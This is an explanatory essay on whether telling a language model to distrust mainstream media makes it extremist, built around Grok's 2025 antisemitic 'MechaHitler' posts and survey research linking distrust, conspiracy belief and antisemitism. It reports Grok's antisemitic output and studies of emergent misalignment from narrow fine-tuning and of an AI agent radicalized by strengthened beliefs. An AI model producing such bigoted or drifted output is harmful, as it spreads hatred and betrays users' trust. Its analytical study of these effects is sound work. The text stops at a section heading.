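# Does telling a language model to distrust mainstream sources make it extremist?

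## What does the claim say, and what would count as evidence?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Companies that build chatbots on these models give them standing instructions, including some about which sources to believe. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instructed its chatbot Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, 2025). Within days Grok was posting antisemitic remarks on the social network X and calling itself "MechaHitler" (NPR, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). People began to ask whether the instruction had led to the posts, and whether telling any model to distrust mainstream sources would make it extremist.

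Taken literally, the July line requires little. It covers subjective viewpoints, not reports of fact, and in a later version of the prompt, printed in BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses*, it follows a request for "diverse sources representing all parties". It still goes further than xAI's wording of two months earlier, which Quiroz-Gutierrez describes as a warning not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. That earlier wording amounts to scepticism, which means withholding belief until one has checked the evidence, whoever the source is. The July line tells the model what to conclude before it checks, which is closer to institutional distrust, meaning low confidence in particular institutions such as the press, government or science. Neither version of the prompt mentions anything like what psychologists call generalized distrust, a lasting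 belief that other people and society at large are untrustworthy and exploitative.

### The argument and its popular version

The worry rests on three links:

1. In people, distrust correlates with extremist attitudes.
2. Language models learn that correlation from the text people write.
3. An instruction to distrust therefore makes a model express the correlated attitudes too, although nobody asked for them.

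Someone could accept the survey findings about people and still reject the conclusion about models. A model might have learned that distrust and antisemitism often go together and still write like a careful media critic when told to doubt newspapers. The conclusion could also be true for a reason unrelated to human psychology. A model that discounts mainstream sources has to cite something else, and the remaining sources may be worse. This effect, source substitution, doesn't require any change in the character the model's answers express.

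Cooper (2025), a senior editor at *The American Prospect*, gave the popular version of the argument nine days after the Grok posts. Cooper argues that chatbots seem "woke" because companies train them to be helpful, kind and truthful and to avoid bigotry. Training one to be anti-woke is therefore "to activate every antisocial association in the English language", including Nazism. The AI researcher Andreas Schou told Cooper that Musk keeps insisting that his project differs from Nazism, but that the statistics of the language do not support him. Cooper's main evidence is an experiment in which a model began to praise Hitler after researchers trained it to write insecure computer code.

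This claim is bolder than the one about distrust, because Cooper is writing about an attempt to reverse a model's whole social manner, whereas an instruction to assume media bias reverses one judgement about one kind of source. Cooper also leaves open whether xAI had retrained Grok, rewritten its instructions or done both, and the difference matters. The journalist Max Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, reports the common objection that editing a prompt is generally not enough to change a model's personality so completely. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Mecha-Hitler, Grok, and why it's so hard*, guessed for much the same reason that xAI had retrained Grok.

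Goedecke agrees with Cooper that traits lie near one another in a model, but doubts that we can draw a moral lesson from this. He points out that in the 1980s, "dungeons and dragons" would have been close to satanic ritual sacrifice in the space of human language. Writing about distrustful people likewise includes what their critics say about them, so a model could learn an association that is stronger than the real one, or one that was never real.

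In *The Road to MechaHitler*, the economist Paul Krugman reaches Cooper's conclusion by a different argument. He argues that models usually summarise informed opinion fairly well, so the only way to move Grok to the right was to get it to accept conspiracy theories, many of which involve antisemitism. His argument concerns the content of the beliefs, not which other beliefs they tend to occur with. Krugman says he has no expertise in the technology, and his argument makes the large assumption that no conservative position is compatible with informed opinion.

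### How an instruction reaches a model

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and distrust can enter at more than one of them. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next word in an enormous collection of books, news and forum threads. An automatic procedure compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. If a model learns which human attitudes go together, it learns most of this during pretraining.

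A pretrained model can continue either a conspiracy forum post or an encyclopedia entry. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers give it example conversations and adjust its weights to make helpful and accurate answers more likely and harmful ones less likely. When people's ratings of the answers guide the adjustment, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the "RLHF" in many articles about Grok.

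Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which also changes its weights. The insecure-code experiment that impressed Cooper used fine-tuning. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes how 6,000 examples of faulty code produced emergent misalignment, its term for broadly harmful behaviour after training on a narrow task.

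A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer writes and the model receives before every conversation. The developer can change it without retraining the model or altering its weights. The Grok line was part of a system prompt, so evidence from fine-tuning, which does alter the weights, does not settle what such a line can do.

User memory is a note about a user that the chatbot's software stores and adds to the model's input in later conversations. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested how such notes affect which sources a model cites. One note began "User does not trust the mainstream media." This describes the user's opinion without asking the model to share it, so a model that changes its answer may simply be giving the user what they seem to want.

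The remaining term, persona, means the character, with its views and manner, that a model's answers express. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would give the answer in a training example, and expecting the Assistant to become more like that character, so that one behaviour is evidence about the whole character. If the same holds for instructions, a line about biased media might be evidence about who is speaking. However, they are unsure how complete their account is, and such a line would fit many speakers, from a press ombudsman to a neo-Nazi.

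### How psychologists measure attitudes

The evidence about people comes mostly from attitude scales, which are sets of statements that respondents rate for agreement or likelihood. A respondent's score is usually the average of their ratings. *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures* (Bruder, Haffke and colleagues, 2013) presents a widely used scale, the Conspiracy Mentality Questionnaire. It measures a general readiness to explain events by the secret plots of powerful groups, which is called conspiracy mentality. Respondents rate how likely each of its five statements is to be true, from 0 (certainly not) to 10 (certain).

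The 1,640 people who took the English version gave these average answers:

| Statement, in brief | Average (0–10) |
|---|---|
| Politicians usually hide their true motives | 8.12 |
| The public never hears of many very important things | 8.00 |
| Secret organisations greatly influence political decisions | 6.54 |
| Seemingly unconnected events often result from secret activities | 4.69 |
| Government agencies closely monitor all citizens | 3.90 |

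These respondents were online volunteers for a study of conspiracy theories, so their averages may be higher than the general public's. The differences between the statements are more informative. Many people who believe in no conspiracy would agree that politicians hide their motives. Suppose an instruction moved a model's answers on the top two statements from 3 to 8 and left the other three unchanged. Its overall score would rise by two points, even though it had not endorsed any conspiracy. Anyone who gives such questionnaires to a model needs to look at the individual answers as well as the overall score.

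To see whether two attitudes go together, researchers compute a correlation coefficient, written *r*. They express each person's score on each scale as a distance above or below the average, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the scores spread). They then multiply each person's two distances and average the products to get *r*, which runs from −1 to +1. At 0 the scores have no straight-line relation, and at either extreme one score exactly determines the other. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in one score that the other can predict.

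*Meaningful Associations Redux* repeats the customary guide that a correlation of 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large. Most correlations found in this field are at the low end. *Proposing Necessary but Not Sufficient Conditions Analysis* cites a survey of 708 correlations between individual differences and various outcomes, in which half were below 0.19 and fewer than 3% exceeded 0.50.

*Populist attitudes and belief in conspiracy theories* reports a correlation (*r*) of 0.40 between the two, so each predicts about 16% of the variation in the other. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, someone in the more populist half of the sample has roughly a 63% chance of being in the more conspiracy-minded half, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. *Paranoid beliefs and conspiracy mentality are associated with different forms of mistrust* found a correlation of only 0.11 between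 conspiracy mentality and paranoid beliefs in representative samples from three nations, which makes the equivalent chance about 54%. Several earlier studies, mostly of students or volunteers, had found moderate to high correlations between these two.

A correlation is also weak evidence of what the typical distrustful person thinks. If 45 of 500 distrustful people hold some extremist view, against 15 of 500 other people, the rate is three times as high among the distrustful, and the correlation between distrust and the view is about 0.13. But the other 455 distrustful people do not hold the view, so a model that imitated a typical distrustful person would not express it either.

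A correlation also doesn't show what causes what. *Ten quick tips for getting the most scientific value* gives the example of ice cream sales and swimming accidents, which rise together because summer increases both. This seriously limits what we can learn from surveys of people, but it matters less than one might expect for a language model, which can use a pattern to predict text whatever caused the pattern.

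### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

"Extremist" covers too much to test at once. An instruction to distrust the media might change a model in at least four ways, which differ greatly in severity. A question that Hagar asked six models can illustrate these: is election fraud likely to help decide the 2026 US midterm elections?

- **More scepticism.** The answer notes that press reports lean on officials' statements, and looks for court records.
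- **More citation of fringe sources.** The answer links to a site that makes false claims about the vote.
- **Agreement with conspiracy claims.** The answer asserts that a hidden group is rigging the count.
- **Endorsement of antisemitic or authoritarian views.** The answer blames Jews for the rigging, or recommends that a strong leader set the result aside.

A model that applies the same scepticism to every source should come to distrust fringe sources more than newspapers, because fringe claims hold up less often when checked. If the model starts to cite fringe sources more, it is probably applying that scepticism only to mainstream ones.

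An answer can also cite an article in order to rebut it. Hagar gave each model ten fixed search results per question, one of which advanced a false claim or conspiracy theory. With the media-distrust note in memory, answers cited that article 6.3 percentage points more often on average. Hagar writes that citation "does not necessarily imply endorsement", though it does expose readers to the material. Counting links can't distinguish endorsement from rebuttal, so someone has to read the answers.

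The step from conspiracy claims to bigotry also needs its own evidence. Bruder and colleagues asked about theories such as the assassination of Princess Diana and a suppressed cure for cancer, which people can believe without holding any view about Jews. Even within conspiracy belief, researchers distinguish a general mindset from belief in particular theories, and all eight studies in *Emotional pathways linking relative deprivation experiences to conspiracy beliefs* measured the two separately. Authoritarianism fits even less well with conspiracy belief. Psychologists' usual scale for authoritarianism, right-wing authoritarianism, measures submission to established authority, aggression in its name and attachment to convention. Earlier work that Bruder and colleagues cite links conspiracy belief to negative attitudes towards authority, so a model could move towards conspiracy belief and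 away from authoritarianism, or the reverse.

To support the strong form of the claim, a test has to find spillover, meaning a change in attitudes that the instruction did not mention, and show that the distrust caused it. Hagar's experiment included a placebo, a note that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk, to check whether any note at all would alter the citations. It had no detectable effect. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), experimenters strengthened one belief in an AI agent, then gave it the same questionnaire about a related belief and about one the agent had picked as unimportant. Scores on the related belief rose too, while those on the unimportant one stayed low. If all the scores had risen, the agent might just have been drifting upwards or agreeing with everything. But the related belief was chosen to be close to the first, and antisemitism is much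 further from "the media are biased".

The wording of the instruction needs the same care. The second sentence of Hagar's distrust note said the user was developing a theory about the integrity of the midterms, and that sentence alone could have pulled in the conspiracy articles. Grok's prompt is even harder to interpret, because the same update included an instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. In an explanation that Willison (2025) quotes, xAI blamed three other lines, none of which mentions the media.

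## Do distrustful people believe more conspiracy theories?

Dozens of studies have found that distrustful people believe more conspiracy theories on average. The link is moderate, and its strength depends on whom people distrust. One study that compared several targets found the strongest link for distrust of politics and a weak one for distrust of the media, which is a problem for an argument that starts from an instruction about the media.

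### Kinds of distrust

Generalized distrust is distrust of other people and society, while institutional distrust is directed at particular institutions. Psychologists also study epistemic mistrust, a reluctance to learn from what others say, however good the information is. Someone with this attitude discounts a doctor's advice because it comes from another person, whereas a sceptic would ask for the evidence and accept the advice if the evidence was good.

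Questionnaires approach these attitudes with rather different items:

| Attitude | Sample item |
|---|---|
| Generalized distrust | "Most people would tell a lie if they could gain by it." |
| Institutional distrust | How far do you trust the Ministry of Health, from 1 (absolutely not) to 10 (absolutely)? |
| Epistemic mistrust | When people tell me something, I assume they want something from me. |
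| Scepticism | I look for evidence before I believe a claim, even from a source I like. |

The item about lying comes from a cynicism scale in Thielmann and Hilbig's *Generalized Dispositional Distrust as the Common Core of Populism and Conspiracy Mentality* (2023). The ministry question paraphrases one that Slovak adults answered in Adamus, Šrol and colleagues' *Longitudinal analysis shows possible distinct patterns of associations between conspiracy beliefs* (2025). The other two are illustrations, not items from a published scale.

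Low trust is also not quite the same as distrust. Someone who has never thought about the European Medicines Agency might rate their trust in it at 4 out of 10 without suspecting it of anything. Thielmann notes in *On the interplay of (dis)trust, conspiracy beliefs, and populism* that some scholars therefore treat the two as separate, but prefers to treat them as opposite ends of one scale because hardly anybody trusts and distrusts the same institution at once. Most of the surveys below measure trust and count a low score as distrust, so they group people who are suspicious of an institution with people who just don't think much of it. An instruction to assume that the media are biased is closer to the first group's attitude.

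Scepticism causes a similar problem in measures of conspiracy mentality. A scale with a single total, like the Conspiracy Mentality Questionnaire, can't separate rational scepticism from conspiracy ideation, the tendency to believe in secret plots. The psychologists Stojanov and Halberstadt designed their 2019 Conspiracy Mentality Scale to measure the two separately.

Liberal political theory regards some distrust as vigilance, which helps citizens guard against abuses of power. Thielmann similarly distinguishes this vigilance from the broader political distrust that can impair government. But Thielmann doubts that established democracies still need much vigilance, since courts and other safeguards now guard against such abuses. That seems optimistic, because these safeguards depend partly on journalists and voters who suspect that something is wrong. A vigilant citizen and a conspiracy theorist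 can give the same answer to a question about trust in government.

### The disposition behind populism and conspiracy belief

Populists see politics as a struggle between decent ordinary people and a corrupt elite, and many also believe conspiracy theories. Thielmann and Hilbig proposed that generalized distrust underlies both attitudes. Their definition of this distrust explicitly excludes distrust of specific people or institutions, such as politicians and parties.

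In three studies, 1,888 people rated the same 48 statements from 1 to 5. The statements came from two scales of populism and two of conspiracy mentality. Thielmann and Hilbig used a bifactor model to find out how much the four scales had in common. The model assumes that a person's answer to each statement depends on two hidden scores, a general one that affects the answers to all 48 statements and a separate one for the scale the statement came from. It treats all these scores as uncorrelated, so whatever the four scales share has to go into the general score, which is the "common core".

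Every statement has a loading on each of its two scores, which works like a correlation. In the third study the median loadings were 0.58 on the core and 0.46 on the scale's own score. For a statement with exactly those loadings, the core explains 34% of the variation in people's answers (0.58 squared) and the scale's own score explains 21%. The remaining 45% is unexplained. The core therefore accounts for about 61% of the variation that the model can explain. Thielmann and Hilbig calculated this share over all the statements in each study:

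| Study | Country | People | Core's share of explained variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United Kingdom | 397 | 46% |
| 2 | Germany | 793 | 52% |
| 3 | Germany | 698 | 59% |

By the usual rule of thumb, a share above 80% would mean that the scales measured practically the same thing. So populism and conspiracy mentality overlap heavily, but a good deal of each is distinct from the other.

In all three studies the data favoured the bifactor model over a model without a common core by odds of at least 1,000 to 1. The bifactor model could still describe the answers poorly, because these odds only show that it fit better than the alternatives. Thielmann and Hilbig call the fit of the model without a core acceptable, but it scored between 0.67 and 0.75 on a common fit index for which Adamus and colleagues require 0.90.

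The statements most typical of the core ranged from "The system is stacked against people like me" to the claim that the government permits or commits terrorism on its own soil. A low opinion of people in power recurred in these statements. Some of the overlap may therefore come from the questionnaires, since the populism and conspiracy scales both include various questions about whether people in power can be trusted.

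The German studies also measured personality. Narcissism, psychopathy and other aversive traits share a tendency to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense, along with beliefs that justify doing so. Psychologists call this the Dark Factor. It correlated with the common core at 0.27 in the second study and 0.34 in the third, and it predicted the core better than any of six basic personality traits did.

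To see whether distrust explained this link, the third study measured five beliefs:

- that people in general are not to be trusted
- that people act out of self-interest (cynicism)
- that the social world is dangerous
- that it is a competitive jungle
- that one is oneself often a victim of injustice

All five beliefs correlated with the core (median 0.41) and were mostly unrelated to what was specific to each scale. Thielmann and Hilbig then predicted the core from the Dark Factor and the five beliefs together. The beliefs alone explained 40.6% of the variation in the core. Adding the Dark Factor raised this to 40.8%, and its own effect was indistinguishable from zero. So among equally distrustful people, the more aversive ones were no more populist or conspiracy-minded than the rest.

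This result is not very surprising, because the definition of the Dark Factor already includes self-justifying beliefs, and distrust is prominent among them. People score higher on the jungle scale if they agree, for example, that others mostly want to cheat them and that it is wise to strike first, so the scale should account for much of the effect of an aversive personality. The analysis also cannot show that distrust produces the other attitudes. Participants answered the distrust scales months before the populism and conspiracy ones, but they may have held all of these attitudes for years.

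How distrust is defined matters more to the argument about language models than these statistical doubts. Thielmann and Hilbig studied people who think that most others would lie to them and exploit them. Assuming that the media are biased, as a model might be instructed to do, does not require that belief, and a person could assume it while trusting neighbours, doctors and courts. Thielmann and Hilbig leave open whether trust in political actors would explain the common core as well as or better than general distrust does. Their studies did not measure trust in the media, and the common core does not cover antisemitism or authoritarianism.

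### How strong the link is, and for which institutions

*The Conspiratorial Mind* (Bowes, Costello and Tasimi, 2023), the broadest meta-analysis, combined 40 studies of trust and conspiracy belief with 67,236 participants. The average correlation was −0.26 (95% confidence interval −0.30 to −0.22), so people with less trust tended to believe more conspiracy theories. At that strength, trust predicts about 7% of the variation in conspiracy belief. Someone in the less trusting half of the population has roughly a 58% chance of being in the more conspiracy-minded half, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

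Bowes and colleagues estimate that the true correlation varies widely around this average from one setting to another, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. If that variation follows a bell curve, the correlation is between about −0.5 and zero in most settings. Some researchers will therefore find a strong link and others almost none, even if neither group has made a mistake.

Conspiracy belief correlated more strongly with several broader outlooks than with low trust. The correlation was 0.39 for seeing the world as dangerous, 0.34 for paranoia and 0.31 for cynicism. These outlooks are closer to Thielmann and Hilbig's generalized distrust than to a low opinion of any one institution.

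Actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to weigh evidence against one's own opinions, correlated with conspiracy belief at −0.25 across six studies. This correlation is about as strong as the one between low trust and conspiracy belief, but in the opposite direction. Actively open-minded thinking isn't identical to scepticism, but it is probably the closest thing to it in the meta-analysis. The result therefore gives some reason to doubt that "check your sources" and "distrust your sources" would have the same side effects.

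Bowes and colleagues found no significant difference between kinds of trust, but their categories were coarse. Of the 98 results they sorted by kind, 35 concerned trust in other people, 29 trust in government and 21 trust in institutions generally. The other 13 concerned medicine, science and a few other categories. There was no separate category for trust in the media.

Studies that ask the same people about several targets find large differences. *Looking for Ties with Secret Agendas During the Pandemic* compared political institutions, medical and scientific institutions, and medical staff in Belgium and France. *Paranoid beliefs and conspiracy mentality are associated with different forms of mistrust*, whose samples came from three nations, included the media. Both report correlations with conspiracy mentality:

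| Trust in | Three nations | Belgium | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political institutions | −0.34 | −0.57 | −0.58 |
| Science (with medicine in Belgium and France) | −0.01 | −0.43 | −0.39 |
| Medical staff | – | −0.08 | 0.01 |
| The media | −0.12 | – | – |
| People in general | −0.19 | – | – |
| Informal sources | 0.13 | – | – |

The Belgian and French figures for politics are more than twice the meta-analytic average. Yet conspiracy-minded people in those countries trusted doctors and nurses about as much as anyone else. They distrusted the organisations but not the staff, which is more consistent with believing that powerful people are plotting than with believing that everybody lies.

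The correlation for the media bears most directly on the instruction to Grok. It is small, at −0.12, which means that distrust of the media predicts between 1% and 2% of the variation in conspiracy mentality. The media's own contribution fell to −0.05 after the researchers allowed for the other kinds of trust. One study isn't conclusive, and the link may be stronger in a country where attitudes to the press divide along party lines. Still, if a language model had learned exactly this pattern, a person's distrust of the media would be poor evidence that they believe in secret plots.

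Conspiracy-minded people do trust some sources, as the positive figure for informal sources shows. *Searching for General Model of Conspiracy Theories* (Kim and Kim, 2020), a survey of 1,525 Koreans, found that belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories was associated with low trust in the government and high trust in social networking services. Thielmann cites earlier work that also found source substitution in people: those high in conspiracy mentality trusted powerful sources such as governments and mainstream media less, but had no such aversion to sources with little power.

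There is also some evidence that conspiracy-minded people mistrust indiscriminately. Frenken and Imhoff, in *Don't trust anybody*, showed 280 people computer-generated faces, each in a trustworthy, a neutral and an untrustworthy version, and asked for quick judgements. Conspiracy-minded participants judged fewer faces trustworthy in all three versions, so they were no better than others at picking out the untrustworthy ones. But the correlation was only −0.13, and it was not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age. The instructions may also have encouraged suspicion by warning that some of the people shown were conspiring.

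### Which comes first?

Distrust might lead people to conspiracy theories, because someone who rejects official accounts needs another explanation. Believing conspiracy theories might equally reduce trust, since it is hard to trust a health ministry you believe is hiding a plot. Something else might also cause both. Adamus and colleagues point out that people in financial difficulty may have been treated badly by institutions, which would give them good reasons to be suspicious.

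A one-time survey can't distinguish these possibilities, so Adamus and colleagues used a survey that asked 925 Slovak adults the same questions in October 2021, summer 2022 and spring 2023. Participants rated their trust in eight institutions, later ten, including the Ministry of Health and the Slovak Academy of Sciences. They also rated 18 unfounded claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that someone had planned the disease long in advance to weaken the economy.

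The researchers analysed the answers in two ways and got different results. Their preregistered model predicted each of a person's scores from that person's scores in the previous round. In this model, low trust predicted higher conspiracy belief in the next round, and conspiracy belief predicted lower trust, so the two seemed to reinforce each other.

But this kind of model can make a lasting difference between people look like a change. A respondent, Jana, might have been distrustful and conspiracy-minded all her adult life. Any single questionnaire score measures her usual views imperfectly, so her low trust in 2021 gives further evidence of those views. It will therefore help predict her conspiracy score in 2022 even if nothing about her has changed.

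The second analysis, a random-intercept model, deals with this by estimating each person's usual level. *Owners of a conspiratorial heart?* applied the same method to loneliness and conspiracy belief. As a simplified example, suppose Jana rates her trust at 3, 4 and 2 in the three rounds, while Peter answers 8 every time. The model sets aside the difference between Jana's average of 3 and Peter's 8. It uses only how far each person is from their own average, so Jana is one point above hers in the second round and one point below it in the third. The model then tests whether people who trust less than they usually do in one round believe in conspiracies more than they usually do in the next.

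People with lower usual trust tended to have higher usual conspiracy belief, and the correlation was very strong (−0.79). The results for changes within a person were inconsistent. People whose trust was below their usual level in the first round had higher conspiracy belief than usual in the second. This pattern did not recur between the second and third rounds, when higher conspiracy belief than usual was instead followed by lower trust than usual. Adamus and colleagues conclude that stable differences between people probably drove the results of their first model.

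The correlation of −0.79 also calls for caution, because it is three times the meta-analytic average. It uses each person's usual level, which contains less random noise than a single score, and this makes correlations larger. The two questionnaires also overlapped a lot. Somebody who believes that COVID-19 vaccines cause infertility can hardly rate the European Medicines Agency as fully trustworthy, so a low rating almost restates the belief.

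*Institutional Distrust* (Merva, Šrol and Čavojová, 2025) also found support for both directions for trust in government, but it drew on the same Slovak project, so it is not independent confirmation. A far larger New Zealand study, *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?* (Albath, Greifeneder and colleagues, 2024), found a comparable pattern for other possible causes of conspiracy belief. It used four annual surveys of 55,269 people, which asked about needs such as belonging and a sense of control. People whose needs went unmet consistently believed more conspiracy theories, but changes in how well a person's needs were met had only small effects.

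Distrust could still have an effect despite these weak results. According to *People do change their beliefs about conspiracy theories*, such changes are infrequent, so a survey of a few rounds records little change that distrust could explain. Distrust could have shaped people's beliefs years before the first questionnaire. Only 925 of the 1,838 people who began the Slovak survey completed it, which makes small effects harder to detect, although those who dropped out did not differ noticeably in trust or conspiracy belief.

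Experiments can show more firmly whether distrust leads to conspiracy beliefs or the reverse, and most of those that Thielmann reviews expose people to a conspiracy theory and measure the effects. In one, participants who watched a 15-minute video claiming that the Moon landing was a hoax trusted the government less afterwards, and still did two weeks later. In another, theories about government involvement in major events made people less willing to take part in politics but did not significantly change their trust in institutions. *Validity testing of the conspiratorial thinking and anti-expert sentiment scales* cites a further experiment in which a conspiracy claim lowered trust even in government institutions unconnected with it. This is the nearest human parallel to spillover in a language model, but the worry about Grok's instruction is about the opposite direction, that distrust will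 lead to conspiracy claims.

Thielmann judges that the evidence is stronger for low trust predicting conspiracy belief than for the reverse. This is a reasonable claim about prediction, but it doesn't show that persuading someone to distrust the press will make them believe in secret plots. The people in these surveys were already distrustful, and had already had whatever experiences made them so. To test whether persuasion has this effect, an experimenter would have to lower people's trust in the press alone, without mentioning any plot, and then measure their other beliefs.

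## Are distrustful people more antisemitic?

Distrustful people are slightly more antisemitic on average, but the link is so weak that distrust alone is poor evidence of what someone thinks about Jews. The link might exist because people who think badly of everyone also think badly of Jews, or because distrustful people are more likely to believe conspiracy theories, and people who believe those are more likely to be antisemitic. Surveys give more support to the second explanation. The link is weak because many distrustful people don't believe conspiracy theories, and many who do aren't antisemitic.

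### Why antisemitism fits conspiracy thinking

A conspiracy theory needs plotters powerful enough to carry out the plot, and many prejudices don't involve seeing a group as powerful. Someone who thinks a minority is lazy or backward is unlikely to suspect it of running the world's banks. But antisemites commonly believe that Jews are rich, organised and secretly in control, so they can cast Jews as the plotters in almost any theory, whether it's about a war, a financial crisis or a pandemic.

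Britt Hadar of Reichman University and four colleagues surveyed 1,765 adults in six countries to test how much this image of power matters. Dolan (2026) describes the survey in *New psychological model explains why antisemitism emerges*. Participants who thought Jews had too much power were more likely to feel threatened by them, and those who felt threatened were more antisemitic. Supporters of social hierarchy feared for their own group's position, while opponents saw Jewish power as an obstacle to equality. The opponents' ideology strengthened this effect only in the United States and Australia.

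Hadar's team asked the same questions about Asian people, whom many also stereotype as successful. Participants thought Jews were more powerful and more malicious than Asian people, and the model explained much less of the anti-Asian prejudice than of the antisemitism. This comparison is more informative than the link between perceived power and antisemitism, because the team measured perceived power with questions such as whether Jews have too much control over financial markets. Agreeing with that is arguably already antisemitic, so part of the link comes from the questions.

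### How strong is the link with conspiracy belief?

Allington, Hirsh and Katz (2023), in *The Relationship Between Antisemitic Attitudes and Conspiracy Beliefs*, analysed a representative survey of 1,722 UK adults from December 2021. They used the twelve-statement Generalised Antisemitism scale, which has two subscales. One covers hostility to Jews as Jews, such as the belief that they have too much power in the media. The other covers hostility to Israel and its supporters, such as the belief that these supporters control the media.

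Conspiracy belief correlated with antisemitism at 0.39, so each predicts about 15% of the variation in the other. The correlation rose to 0.48 when the researchers left out about 100 people whose answers had an unusually large influence on the result. The lower figure is safer to use because those people are also members of the public. Age, gender, ethnicity and education together explained no variation in antisemitism beyond what conspiracy belief explained.

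The survey covered five types of conspiracy belief. The type closest to distrust of the media is "control of information", which includes the claim that scientists suppress evidence to deceive the public. It was the most popular of the five and had the weakest correlation with antisemitism, at 0.28. When the researchers analysed all five types together, its association with antisemitism became slightly negative. So among people equally inclined to the other kinds of conspiracy theory, those who suspected that information was being suppressed were no more antisemitic than the rest.

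The link extends to theories about the pandemic. Allington, Hirsh and Katz (2023), in *Correlation between coronavirus conspiracism and antisemitism*, found a correlation of 0.25 between antisemitism and suspicions about the coronavirus, after allowing for demographic differences and for whether people placed themselves on the left. The dates and numbers show that both papers draw on the same survey, so this is not independent confirmation. Allington and colleagues warn against concluding that pandemic theories made people antisemitic, since the same motives may have drawn people to both. They call for similar research on prejudice against Black, Muslim and Chinese people, to find out how unusual antisemitism is.

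### Cynicism and trust predict much less

The same three researchers had surveyed UK adults twice in late 2020, and the first of these surveys allows a direct comparison between distrust and conspiracy belief. In October they asked 809 volunteers from an online platform about 19 attitudes that might predict antisemitism. Three of these measured distrust:

- **Political cynicism**, for example that politicians only want to get and keep power.
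- **Social cynicism**, for example that people will lie to get ahead.
- **Political trust**, for example that politicians usually mean well.

The table compares their correlations with those for belief in malevolent global conspiracies, such as the theory that small unknown groups really control world politics.

| Attitude | Antisemitism overall | Hostility to Jews | Hostility to Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
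| Belief in global conspiracies | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Political cynicism | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Social cynicism | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Political trust | −0.07 | 0.04 | −0.16 |

Belief in global conspiracies predicts about 12% of the variation in antisemitism. Political cynicism predicts 2%, social cynicism about 1% and political trust less than 1%. The difference between belief in global conspiracies and political cynicism is too large to be an accident of sampling, because their 95% confidence intervals (0.28 to 0.40 and 0.07 to 0.21) don't overlap.

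Political distrust was almost unrelated to hostility to Jews in particular. People who trusted politicians were, if anything, marginally more hostile, though the difference could easily be chance. Social cynicism predicted hostility slightly better, at 0.10. It is also the measure closest to the generalized distrust that Thielmann and Hilbig found behind populism and conspiracy mentality.

Conspiracy belief could account for all of this weak link. Take someone whose trust is one standard deviation below average. On the average correlation that Bowes and colleagues found, this person's conspiracy belief will tend to be 0.26 standard deviations above average. Each standard deviation of conspiracy belief goes with 0.39 standard deviations of antisemitism. If distrust goes with antisemitism only because both go with conspiracy belief, the correlation between them should be the product:

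0.26 × 0.39 ≈ 0.10

The correlations for the three measures of distrust in the October survey range from 0.07 to 0.14, which leaves little for a direct link to explain. Distrust of the media had a correlation of 0.12 with conspiracy mentality in the three-nation study, and the same calculation gives about 0.05 for its correlation with antisemitism. Distrust of the media would then predict roughly a quarter of one percent of the variation in antisemitism. This estimate is rough because it combines different questionnaires and countries, and the October survey did not ask about trust in the media.

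The October sample was also unrepresentative. Half of the volunteers were 25 or younger, and 55% placed themselves on the left. The second survey, of 1,853 adults in December 2020, was more representative, but the researchers used it to retest only the three strongest predictors, which did not include cynicism or trust.

Those three strongest predictors all go well beyond doubting what one hears:

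| Predictor | Antisemitism overall | Hostility to Jews | Hostility to Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-hierarchical aggression | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Belief in global conspiracies | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Support for totalitarian government | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

People high in anti-hierarchical aggression want to overthrow those at the top of society, by violence if necessary, and look forward to their suffering. People who score high on the totalitarianism scale agree, for example, that great changes for the good of mankind often require cruelty. Anti-hierarchical aggression was more common on the left and support for totalitarianism on the right, which helps explain why researchers find antisemites on both sides.

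Each of the three still predicted antisemitism when the researchers analysed them together. Along with age, gender, ethnicity and education, they explained 29% of the variation. Someone who thinks all politicians are liars doesn't necessarily want a revolution or a ruthless state, so ordinary distrust doesn't include most of what predicts antisemitism here.

### The dispute over hostility to Israel

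Scholars disagree about which statements about Israel are antisemitic. Many governments have adopted the definition of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance. Its critics responded with a rival definition, the Jerusalem Declaration. Another group wrote the Nexus Document, which its supporters present as a clarification. Allington and colleagues point out that statements about Israel can be antisemitic under all three. This agreement is a good reason to ask about Israel, but it doesn't settle whether a particular question measures antisemitism or strong political disapproval.

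Other researchers treat anti-Jewish and anti-Israel sentiment as separate dimensions. PsyPost's *Antisemitism but not criticism of Israel associated with support for political violence* reports one such survey, of 542 US adults, in which anti-Jewish but not anti-Israel sentiment was associated with support for political violence.

How closely distrust is linked to antisemitism depends on whether hostility to Israel counts as antisemitism. Political cynicism correlated with hostility to Israel at 0.16 but with hostility to Jews at only 0.07, so the overall correlation of 0.14 comes more from the questions about Israel. If those questions don't measure antisemitism, political cynicism is almost unrelated to it. Conspiracy belief is linked to antisemitism either way, because it correlates more strongly with hostility to Jews than with hostility to Israel.

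Suspicion about the coronavirus had a weak correlation of 0.14 with hostility to Israel, and the correlation fell to zero once the researchers controlled for hostility to Jews. People who were hostile to Israel but not to Jews were therefore no more suspicious about the virus than anyone else.

### Mistrust in a German sample

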